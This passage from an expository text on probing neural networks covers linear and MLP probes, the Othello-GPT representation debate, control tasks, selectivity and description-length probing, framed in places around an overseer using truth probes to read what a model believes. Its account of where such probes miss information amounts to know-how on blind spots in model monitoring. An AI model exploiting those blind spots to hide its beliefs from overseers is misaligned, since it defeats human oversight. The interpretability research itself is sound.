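| −1 | −1 | Yes | +1 |

This pattern, in which the answer depends on whether two things match, is the exclusive-or problem. A linear probe computes the score w₁a + w₂s + b and answers yes if it is positive. For the two "yes" rows the scores are w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b, which add up to 2b, so *b* must be positive. For the two "no" rows the scores also add up to 2b, so *b* cannot be positive, and therefore no linear probe can classify all four rows correctly.

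Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, does even worse than this suggests. A row's margin is its score if the answer is yes and minus its score if the answer is no, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The four margins add up to zero. Because a wrong prediction raises cross-entropy more than an equally confident right one lowers it, the average loss is lowest when all four margins are zero. The trained probe therefore has zero weights and gives every case a probability of 50%. The same happens in any balanced dataset where the two classes have the same average activation vector, whatever the number of dimensions.

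A better line, with score s − a + 1, gets 75% because it is wrong only for the false statement where Noor saw the swap. But it gives the wrong answer there with high confidence, which raises its average cross-entropy to 1.44 bits, against 1 bit for answering 50% every time, so logistic regression doesn't produce this line. In a finite sample the clusters won't be exactly equal, and the resulting tiny weights can give an accuracy of 25% or 75% more or less by chance, so cross-entropy is a better guide than accuracy.

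If the linear probe is given the product *a* × *s* as a third input, it can get 100% by putting all its weight on the product. An MLP probe with two hidden units can get 100% from *a* and *s* alone, since the absolute value of *a* + *s* is 2 in the "yes" rows and 0 in the others.

It is hard to know which product of activations to add. Cover showed that his count also applies to curved boundaries if one treats each product as an extra dimension. A probe with 4,096 activations, all their squares and all their pairwise products has about 8.4 million weights, and at two examples per weight it could fit random labels for nearly 17 million examples. Adding all these terms to capture a rule with four cases therefore raises the probe's capacity about two-thousandfold.

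It's also debatable whether the linear probe gives the wrong result here. The activations encode what is true and what Noor saw, but nothing in them combines the two. An overseer might reasonably conclude that this layer hasn't computed what Noor believes. An overseer who suspects that both parts are there can fit a linear probe to each and combine the outputs herself.

### Black and white, mine and yours

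A network that plays the board game Othello is a real example, which researchers at first misread. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The network received each game only as a list of moves, such as "C5, D6", without the board positions. Its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

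To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. An MLP probe with one hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network and more than 25% of the time on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

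Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted the second part. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes finding individual neurons that fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. The network predicts moves for both players, and white's legal moves are those that black would have if every disc changed colour. Its predictions therefore depend on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move.

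Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table gives the probes' error rates at three of the eight depths they tested. Where the best depth differs between probes, it gives each probe's error rate at its own best depth.

| Probe and labels | First depth | Fourth depth | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 37.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
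| MLP: black, white, empty | 36.6% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 9.1% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

With the new labels, the linear probe beat the MLP probe. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for its own linear probes, up to 99.5%. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board from them with up to 99% accuracy.

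The original failure was another case of the exclusive-or problem. A disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white. Over a whole game, black discs are "mine" about half the time and so are white ones, so the two colours have nearly the same average activation vector and logistic regression can barely separate them. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which is close to the error rate both groups found. Nanda suspected that the MLP probe had computed the colour by combining whose turn it was with whose disc it was.

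Nanda also found that a linear probe trained only on odd moves, when black is to play, was almost perfect. On those moves, "black" and "mine" are the same label. So a linear probe can decode the colour of a disc from this network on one set of positions but not on a larger set that includes it, with no change to the network or the probe.

Nanda says that before the result was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of the original study, thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Wattenberg then co-authored the work that found the linear representation.

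The Othello result doesn't show that every nonlinear representation is a linear one with the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly and distance squared linearly, and there is some reason to prefer the second description, because gravity depends on the square. If any relabelling were allowed, almost every representation would count as linear. A researcher who tries a hundred labellings and reports the best has used a larger family of probes than she admits, because part of the computation has moved from the probe into the labels. The Othello relabelling is convincing because it is simple, fits the rules of the game and works on every square.

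### Circles, shells and syntax trees

Some features don't look linear even after researchers reconsider how to label them. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in models doing addition.

A linear probe can often decode information that a network arranges in a circle. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line can separate each day from the other six, so a probe with seven outputs can name the day. It can also pick out the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent. But if the months lie on a circle, a linear probe can't separate every other month from the rest, because the two groups alternate around the circle. There is also no single direction along which the days run from first to last, so the circle is evidence against the idea that each feature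 has a single direction.

Shells are harder for a linear probe to separate. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that GRUs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, encode some information, such as a token's position, in concentric shells like the layers of an onion. If two classes lie on an inner and an outer shell with the same centre, their average vectors are the same, so logistic regression learns nothing, although the squared length of the vector would separate them.

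Grammar is a less artificial case. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced a probe that looks for a linear transformation of word vectors after which the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. White and colleagues replaced the linear transformation with a nonlinear one in 2021. Lee and colleagues report that this recovered the trees more accurately in several languages, so the linear probe had found only part of the syntax.

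Linear probes can also miss facts that a model has learned. In 2024, Hernandez and colleagues tried to use a linear map to turn a model's vector for a subject into its vector for a related object. This worked for countries and their capitals but failed for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. Merullo and colleagues later found that such maps tend to work when the subject and object often appear together in the training data. This is a problem for an overseer, who is likely to need a probe most for things that few people have written about.

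### When a linear probe fails

Early users of probes often assumed that if a probe failed, the information was absent. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper that takes low accuracy to suggest that the information isn't represented in the network's state, and a 2017 paper that draws the same conclusion but adds that the information might merely not be encoded in a useful way. A failed linear probe shows only that training on these examples didn't find a weighted sum of this layer's activations that predicts these labels. The cause may be the probe, the layer, the labels or the model.

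A researcher who suspects that a linear probe failed because of its own limits can give it more examples or try an MLP. If the MLP succeeds, she should also run it on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did. Their error rate was 1.7% on the trained network and 25% on the untrained one, which showed that training made the difference but not whether the network or the probe did the last step of the computation.

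Checking other layers takes little extra work, and it matters because information can fade as well as build up from layer to layer. Averaged across models, Li and Subramani's linear probes identified the base form of a Turkish word with about 95% accuracy in the early layers and about 25% in the late ones. MLP probes did only slightly better, so in that case a stronger probe would not have made up for probing the wrong layer.

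Bad labels are the hardest fault to find, because there is no list of alternative labels to try. Li and colleagues' labels were perfectly accurate, since a short program can compute the colour of every disc, but they were still the wrong ones for a linear probe. Nanda found better ones by studying neurons. The MLP probe's success was a useful hint that there was something to find.

Sometimes the model really doesn't have the information, but even then the reason can be unclear. Nanda and colleagues' probes became less accurate towards the end of a game. They couldn't tell whether the network stops tracking the whole board at that stage because simpler rules are enough to find a legal move, or relies on simpler rules because it has trouble tracking the board.

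Li and colleagues also had a good reason to keep looking after their linear probes failed. A network that almost never makes an illegal move is probably keeping track of the board somehow. An overseer looking for something that the model's outputs don't reveal has no such clue, so she has less reason to try another layer or a different set of labels before concluding that the model doesn't know.

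## Control tasks and selectivity

When a researcher switches to an MLP probe because a linear one failed, the stronger probe may succeed by memorising labels for words that reappear in the test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise and comparing that with its score on the real task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the work, Hewitt compares the network to a camera. We can train a classifier on a camera's photographs, but nobody would say the camera had learned to classify images.

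### A random label for every word

Their main example is part of speech. The Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with their grammar, uses 45 tags for this, including tags for punctuation. Hewitt and Liang built a control task from it as follows:

1. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, so that common tags come up more often.
2. Give the word that label everywhere, whatever the context.
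3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations twice, once on the real tags and once on the random labels.
4. Score both probes on held-out sentences and subtract the control score from the real one.

The difference is the probe's selectivity. They illustrate the labels with two sentences, "The cat ran quickly." and "The dog ran after!":

| Word | Part of speech | Control label |
|---|---|---|
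| The | determiner | 10 |
| cat | noun | 37 |
| dog | noun | 15 |
| ran | past-tense verb | 10 |
| quickly | adverb | 15 |
| after | preposition | 42 |
| . | end punctuation | 3 |
| ! | end punctuation | 42 |

"Cat" and "dog" are both nouns but have different control labels, while "the" and "ran" share one. No network can have learned these labels in advance. To predict them correctly, the probe has to identify the word each vector came from and memorize that word's label. It can't memorize labels for words missing from its training sentences, so the highest possible control score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus a little from chance.

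### What limits a probe's memory

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences, using activations from the first contextual layer of ELMo. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
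| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the large MLP can also learn an arbitrary label for almost every word. Its 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech nonlinearly. The linear probe also gets 71% of the random labels right, which fits Cover's result that linear classifiers with many inputs can fit many arbitrary labels.

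Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten lowered the MLP's score by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 points on the control task. Restricting a linear probe to rank 10, so that it could use only ten directions in activation space, had a similar but smaller effect. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also raised selectivity at the right setting. Training on fewer sentences did too, at least for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang argue that this is because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. But a smaller training set also contains fewer of the test words, which lowers the highest possible control score, so part of the gain must come from that.

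Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, switches off random inputs and hidden units during training. It raised the linear probe's selectivity to 29.8 but slightly lowered the MLPs'. Researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test scores, but a probe that memorises words has no such gap, because the same words appear in the test. Stopping training early made little difference for part of speech.

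A harder task is to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Its control randomly assigns every word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. The large MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The nearest equivalent of a linear probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%. The MLP's extra three points on the real task reflect either nonlinear information about syntax or the MLP's ability to memorize, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

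The part-of-speech mistakes are more informative. In the company name "Cara Operations Co.", the large MLP tended to tag "Operations" as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picked up the plural ending and the proper-noun status separately and combined them itself, which the linear probe was less able to do.

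### The layer with the lower accuracy and the higher selectivity

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both with an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input and processed them with random weights. These are the results for linear probes:

| Activations | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
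|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on the second but 5.4 points less selective, because they score 6 points higher on the control task. One explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there use it to guess the tag. Hewitt wrote in his blog post that the result doesn't confirm this explanation and only reopens the question.

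The comparison with the untrained network is more striking for MLPs. They scored 97.1% on it and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone suggests that the second layer adds nothing, but their selectivity was 1.6 and 8.8 respectively. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the second layer can't rely on word identity as they can on the untrained network, and must use something ELMo learned. I think this is too strong. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, but an MLP there still got about 88% of the random labels right.

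### What the subtraction measures

The control score shows how much a probe could have memorised, but it doesn't directly show how much of the probe's score on the real labels came from memorising. A linear probe that can learn 71% of the random labels may have reached 97% on the real ones without memorising anything.

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, as the differences between ELMo's layers show. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Control accuracy rose in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, perhaps because their untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors. Selectivity can therefore differ between two networks because a probe can identify words more easily in one of them, even if both represent grammar equally well.

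This can make selectivity negative for a property that a probe decodes fairly well. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracked twelve properties through the training of two small open language models from the Pythia family. For two of the properties, a word's depth in the syntax tree and its distance from the word it depends on, selectivity was negative at every point measured. Both properties depend mostly on context, so a random label attached to the word was easier to decode than the real one. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, so the trend was informative despite the negative values.

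Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task removes the ambiguity that makes real language difficult, because each word always keeps the same label. A table that looks up each word's training label, and gives the most common label for any new word, solves the task as well as any method can, without learning any parameters. So the control tests for one kind of memorising, and could miss a probe that memorised pairs of neighbouring words.

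Control tasks also fail to detect a probe that computes the answer by learning a general rule. In the earlier example, a layer encodes only whether a statement is true in Noor's story and whether she saw the swap. An MLP with two hidden units can combine these facts and get her belief right every time. If we instead label each story yes or no at random, the probe can do little better than 50%, even on the stories it trained on, because all the stories fall on the same four points. Its selectivity is about 50 points, the maximum for two equally common answers, even though the probe did the last step of the computation itself.

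Barez and colleagues give the standard interpretation of selectivity, that a high value indicates the representation genuinely encodes the property. The two-unit probe is a counterexample, at least if "encodes" means more than containing the information needed to compute the property. As a probe shrinks, it becomes too small to memorize thousands of arbitrary labels long before it becomes too small to compute a simple rule.

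### How close control tasks are to control functions

The case that Zhu and Rudzicz make for treating control tasks and control functions as nearly equivalent depends on an assumption about the random labels. Call the control label *C* and measure selectivity in cross-entropy, as the control task's minus the real task's. Each cross-entropy splits into the same parts as before:

H_q(C | R) − H_q(T | R) = [H(C) − I(C; R) + KL_C] − [H(T) − I(T; R) + KL_T]

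Here KL_C and KL_T are the KL terms for the control probe and the real one. Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the activations, so I(C; R) is zero. The label entropies are constants, and dropping them leaves I(T; R) + KL_C − KL_T. Selectivity therefore estimates the mutual information I(T; R) with an error of KL_C − KL_T. The estimate from a control function has an error of the same form.

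Hewitt and Liang's labels don't satisfy this assumption. Once the labels are drawn, each depends only on the word, and the activations identify the word, so I(C; R) equals H(C) and the first bracket reduces to KL_C. If the activations also determine the real tag, the second bracket reduces to KL_T. That leaves KL_C − KL_T, which measures how much further the probe falls short on the random labels than on the real ones.

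The mutual information has dropped out. This seems to me to favour selectivity, since mutual information is the same whether a network has decrypted a message or merely copied it. But it also means that the equivalence holds for a different control task, one that draws a new label each time a word occurs.

### Shuffled labels on examples that never recur

Many recent studies shuffle the labels among the training examples, train a second probe and report that it fails. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes probes that sort the evidence given to a language model into three classes. Across thirteen models, their accuracy was 69% to 91% with real labels and averaged 33% with shuffled ones. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count is odd or even scored almost 100%, and the controls scored between 49.8% and 50.2%.

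Shuffling the labels reveals very little about a probe's capacity when no example recurs, because even a probe that has memorised every shuffled label still has to guess on new examples. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in the training and test sets, so memorising their labels raises the test score. When nothing recurs, the control score is the chance level, and subtracting it from the real score only gives the accuracy relative to chance. The control can still expose mistakes, such as copies of the same example in the training and test sets.

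Subtracting the control score can even make a probe look better than it is. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) predicted 58 features of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, from the activations of ten models. They scored the probes by R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, which falls below zero when the prediction is worse than always giving the average. Their controls scored between −0.58 and −0.01, so every selectivity was higher than the probe's original score. Wang and colleagues report the same for word sequences that never appeared in training.

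An alternative is to prevent memorising instead of measuring it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which concerns counting the letters in words, keeps every test word out of the training set and argues that this makes a control task unnecessary, which is right as far as memorised words are concerned.

### Object colours in six models

Sometimes a control exposes a problem it wasn't designed to detect. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors. A researcher computes one by subtracting a model's average activations on plain prompts from its average activations on prompts with worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. Adding this vector to the activations on a plain prompt can make the model carry out the task. Nadaf wanted to know whether the answers could also be read from the activations when the vector wasn't added.

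The study used three decoders on 72 cases, one for each pairing of twelve tasks with six models. The logit lens feeds intermediate activations straight into the model's own output layer and needs no training. The tuned lens adds a small learned correction. The third decoder was an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units. A decoder succeeded on an example if the right answer was among its ten top-ranked tokens. As a control for the MLP, Nadaf trained an identical probe with the answers randomly reassigned among the inputs, and required the real probe to beat it by at least 0.05.

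The logit lens could read 61 cases and the tuned lens one more. Only the MLP could read another five, and none of the decoders could read the remaining five. In the clearest of the MLP's five cases, an instruction-tuned Gemma model was asked for the first letter of a word. The logit lens scored 0.08, the MLP 0.91 and the MLP's control 0.35.

On the colours of objects, the MLP scored 0.82 to 0.88 across the six models, but the controls scored 0.88 to 0.99, as high or higher in every model. Nadaf therefore didn't count any of these scores as evidence that the colours were decodable.

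Memorisation didn't help the control, because the test objects were new to it. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that always lists the common ones will usually have the right answer among its top ten without using the activations. The test set was also small, with only 17 objects (20 per cent of 85), so a score of 0.88 means the probe got 15 right. Comparing against a baseline that always lists the most common answers, or counting only the top answer, would also have exposed the problem.

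Nadaf took the result to mean that no decoder could recover the colours from any of the models. The logit lens, however, had scored 0.73 on one Gemma model and 0.60 on one Mistral model. Those scores may have the same flaw, since a model that predicts only that a colour word comes next could rank all eight near the top. With this way of scoring, neither decoder can show whether the models represent the colours of particular objects, so the failed control was a good reason to drop the positive claim but didn't establish the negative one.

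### A control for "is this statement true?"

An overseer who probes for truth has mostly unique statements, so giving each one a random label tests almost nothing. She could instead give a random label to each subject that recurs. If her dataset has twenty statements about copper, she would label all of them true or all of them false at random, do the same for the other subjects, and measure how well the probe learns these labels. A high score would show that the probe can recognise subjects and remember a label for each, which would matter if most of the statements about copper were actually true.

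Another control would shuffle the labels "true" and "false" within each subject, which keeps the share of statements about copper labeled "true" but breaks the link to the facts. Or she could keep whole subjects out of the training set. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did something similar with activations taken while a model reasons step by step. They scored each probe only on questions whose chains of reasoning were not in its training set, because activations from the same chain are strongly correlated.

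She can also design the dataset so that memorising words doesn't pay. Take these four statements:

- The Danube flows through Austria. (true)
- The Danube flows through Spain. (false)
- The Ebro flows through Spain. (true)
- The Ebro flows through Austria. (false)

Every word appears equally often in true and false statements, so a probe can't classify the statements by learning a label for "Danube" or "Spain". It has to use whether the river and the country match. A linear probe can decode this only if the network has already combined the two, but an MLP probe might learn the pairs from its training data, so a researcher should also test it on rivers that weren't in that data.

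Probes can also pick up on surface clues other than words. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only short strings of letters from the text, and leaves whole types of scenario out of training. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) goes further for probes meant to detect whether a model saw a test question during training. It requires, as a control, the strongest classifier that one can build from the surface differences between the seen and unseen questions. In several earlier datasets, the seen and unseen texts came from different dates, and classifiers with no access to the model could tell them apart.

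For a probe meant to detect truth, the strongest text classifier would be another language model that knows the facts. It might match the probe even if nothing were wrong with the probe. The overseer therefore has to restrict the text classifier to features such as vocabulary, length and topic, which means choosing a capacity limit for the baseline too.

The hardest property to control for is one that coincides with truth throughout the training data. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A control would include plausible falsehoods and surprising truths. Statements that are neither true nor false are also useful, because a truth probe should not confidently classify them as either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe with a procedure for marking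 uncertain cases still confidently classified most such statements as true or false.

No random labelling can detect this kind of confusion. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines models in two roles, ally and rival. With an ally, the model is always supposed to give the true answer, so the labels for "true" and "supposed to say" are identical, and a probe trained only on those cases has exactly the same selectivity for both. In the later layers, such a probe ranked false answers above true ones when the model faced a rival. A probe trained on both roles ranked them perfectly in most of the settings tested. The researchers could train it because they knew which property the first probe might be detecting instead of truth and had examples where the two differed.

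## Description length and the trade-off between accuracy and complexity

Control tasks give a probe one score on the real labels and another on random ones, and subtracting one from the other is a fairly arbitrary way to combine them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This single number accounts for both the probe's complexity and its errors.

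### Sending the labels to Bob

Suppose Alice has the activations and labels for *n* examples, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are *K* possible labels and she uses no other information, each label takes log₂ *K* bits.

She can do better if she and Bob share a probe that predicts the labels, because they can then use short codewords for likely labels and long ones for unlikely labels. They can't make every codeword short, though. Bob can tell where each codeword ends only if the lengths ℓ satisfy

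Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1

A 2-bit codeword uses up a quarter of this budget and a 3-bit codeword an eighth. If each label gets a codeword of length −log₂ p, where *p* is the probability that the probe assigns to it, the terms add up to exactly 1, because the probabilities do. If the probabilities are correct, no other choice of lengths gives a shorter message on average. These lengths are seldom whole numbers, but by encoding many labels together Alice can get within about one bit of the ideal for the whole message. Its length is then

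L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the activation vector for example *i* and yᵢ its label. This is the probe's cross-entropy, added up over the examples instead of averaged. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 90% costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gives 1% costs 6.6 bits.

So far the description length has not included the probe itself. If we never counted it, Alice could train a probe large enough to memorise all the labels and send Bob almost nothing. But Bob doesn't have her trained probe, so she must either send it or give him a way to build it.

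### Two ways of charging for the probe

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. Sending every weight at full precision would make the message far too long. Voita and Titov's main probe has about two million weights, which would take about 66 million bits at 32 bits each, while the labels in their experiment take only about 5 million bits without a probe.

Most weights don't need that much precision. Alice and Bob therefore agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. After looking at the data, Alice chooses another distribution β, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for weights that hardly matter. The total cost is

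L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The KL divergence is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The other term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over weights θ drawn from β. Suppose a weight's prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Leaving the weight at its prior takes no bits. Setting it to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. Voita and Titov instead use a prior that favours weights of zero, so that training removes neurons that save fewer bits on the labels than they take to describe.

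The online code avoids sending weights. Alice and Bob agree on the form of the probe, its starting weights and the training procedure. She sends the first block of labels at log₂ K bits each. They both train the probe on that block and end up with identical copies, which she uses to encode the next block and he uses to decode it. Then they retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the cost is

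L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ p_θᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, *i* runs from 1 to S − 1, and *j* runs over the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. The formula has no separate charge for the probe, but a probe that learns slowly makes bad predictions on the early blocks, and Alice pays for them. Each block is new to the probe that predicts it, so the total is a sum of held-out scores at growing training sizes.

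For example, suppose 1,000 binary labels are divided into blocks ending at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Each label in the first block takes one bit to encode. With representation A, the probe learns the pattern from the first block, and each later label takes 0.2 bits. With representation B, each later label takes 0.9 bits until the probe has trained on 400 examples, and 0.2 bits after that.

| Labels | A: bits per label | A: bits | B: bits per label | B: bits |
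|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Total | | 280 | | 490 |

The final accuracies can be equal, so a researcher who trains each probe once, on all the data, may see no difference. The extra 210 bits for B come entirely from slower learning.

Voita and Titov also split the online total into two parts. If the fully trained probe needs 0.2 bits per label, all 1,000 labels take 200 bits. They attribute the rest, 80 bits for A and 290 for B, to the probe itself. A small probe part counts in a representation's favor only if the total is small too. With 1,000 random labels and no repeated examples, the probe has nothing to learn, so its part is almost zero even though the total is about 1,000 bits.

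### Real tags against random ones

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's task of predicting parts of speech from ELMo's activations, and on its control task, which gives each word a random tag. Their probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a type Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Each cell gives the result for the real tags and then for the control. Code lengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits).

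| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Probes on layers 1 and 2 have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, but the variational code is about 20% longer for layer 2. On the control task, the code gets longer with each layer, as word identity becomes harder to read.

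Layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so a probe on it can't tell whether "blind" is a verb or an adjective. This limits its accuracy on the real tags. The random tags depend only on the word, so the probe predicts those more accurately, and selectivity is negative. But the code for the random tags is 64% longer than the code for the real tags. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is wrong here and description length is right. This conclusion is a little too harsh, since a probe with enough training can predict the random tags better from these vectors, although it has to learn far more to do so.

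With the variational code, some of the extra bits needed for the random tags go to describing a larger probe. On layer 0, training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to try several probe sizes to find a selective one, whereas here training determined the size.

Description length also varied less than accuracy with the details of training. Voita and Titov tried ten settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed reversed the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy (from 97.48% and 97.31% to 97.38% and 97.48%), but not by code length. Accuracy can vary much more on other tasks, and in *DirectProbe* it differed by as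 much as 8% between training runs of the same classifier on the meanings of prepositions. Still, all ten of Voita and Titov's settings were MLPs trained in much the same way, so their results don't show that description length is stable across different families of probe.

They then compared ELMo with a version whose weights above layer 0 were random, using seven tasks from another collection. These are the code lengths in kilobits for three of the tasks:

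| Task and code | Layer 0 | Untrained, layer 1 | Trained, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, variational | 483 | 273 | 209 |
| Part of speech, online | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase, variational | 1,181 | 877 | 603 |
| Type of phrase, online | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing, variational | 57.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing, online | 60 | 65 | 51 |

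Layer 1 of the trained network has the shortest code in every row. On part of speech, its accuracy is only about two points higher than the untrained network's (97.8% against 95.7%), but the untrained network's online code is 53% longer.

The variational and online codes agree less closely than Voita and Titov suggest. Voita and Titov stress the agreement, which surprised them because earlier work on images had found that variational codes compressed labels very poorly. For types of phrase, the untrained network's saving over layer 0 is 53% of the trained network's by the variational code, but only 12% by the online code. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the codes rank the two networks differently on layer 2. The variational code is shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for the trained one), while the online code is shorter for the trained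 network (55 kilobits, against 65 for the untrained one). Both codes are upper bounds on the shortest possible message, and nobody knows how loose either bound is.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Adding the bits for the probe to the bits for the labels fixes the weight given to simplicity relative to accuracy. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues argue for reporting the whole trade-off instead. They train many probes on a representation and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have accuracies of 90%, 94% and 93%, and complexities of 10, 30 and 40. The probe with 93% accuracy is not Pareto optimal, because the one with 94% is both simpler and more accurate. The other two are Pareto optimal and form the frontier. To compare representations with a single number,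 one can use the hypervolume, which is the area under the frontier up to some maximum complexity.

Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of a linear probe by the rank of its weight matrix and by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and a rough measure of its size. For MLP probes, they shuffled the labels of individual training examples and measured how many of the shuffled labels the probe could fit.

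They compared BERT with much cruder representations, including one-hot codes. In its simplest form, a word's one-hot code is a vector with a 1 in the position reserved for that word and 0 everywhere else, so it identifies the word but contains no information about the sentence. When only simplicity counted, one-hot codes beat BERT in every language tested. For predicting part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of the nuclear norm.

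This happens because the word is usually the best single clue to its part of speech, and a very simple probe can't use much else. Looking up each word's label in the training data is 86% accurate in English and 72% to 87% accurate in the other four languages. The comparison may also favour one-hot codes slightly, because training adjusted their vectors along with the probe, while the nuclear norm covers only the probe's matrix. But this adjustment isn't the main reason, because fixed random vectors, one for each word, also beat BERT in almost every case when the probe had to be simple.

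Pimentel and colleagues call it nonsensical to conclude that one-hot codes contain more grammar than BERT. They attribute the result to the tasks being too easy and propose a harder one, in which the probe recovers a sentence's whole syntax tree by finding the word on which each word depends. On that task, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes. BERT also came first in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi fastText scored higher, with 0.27 to BERT's 0.25.

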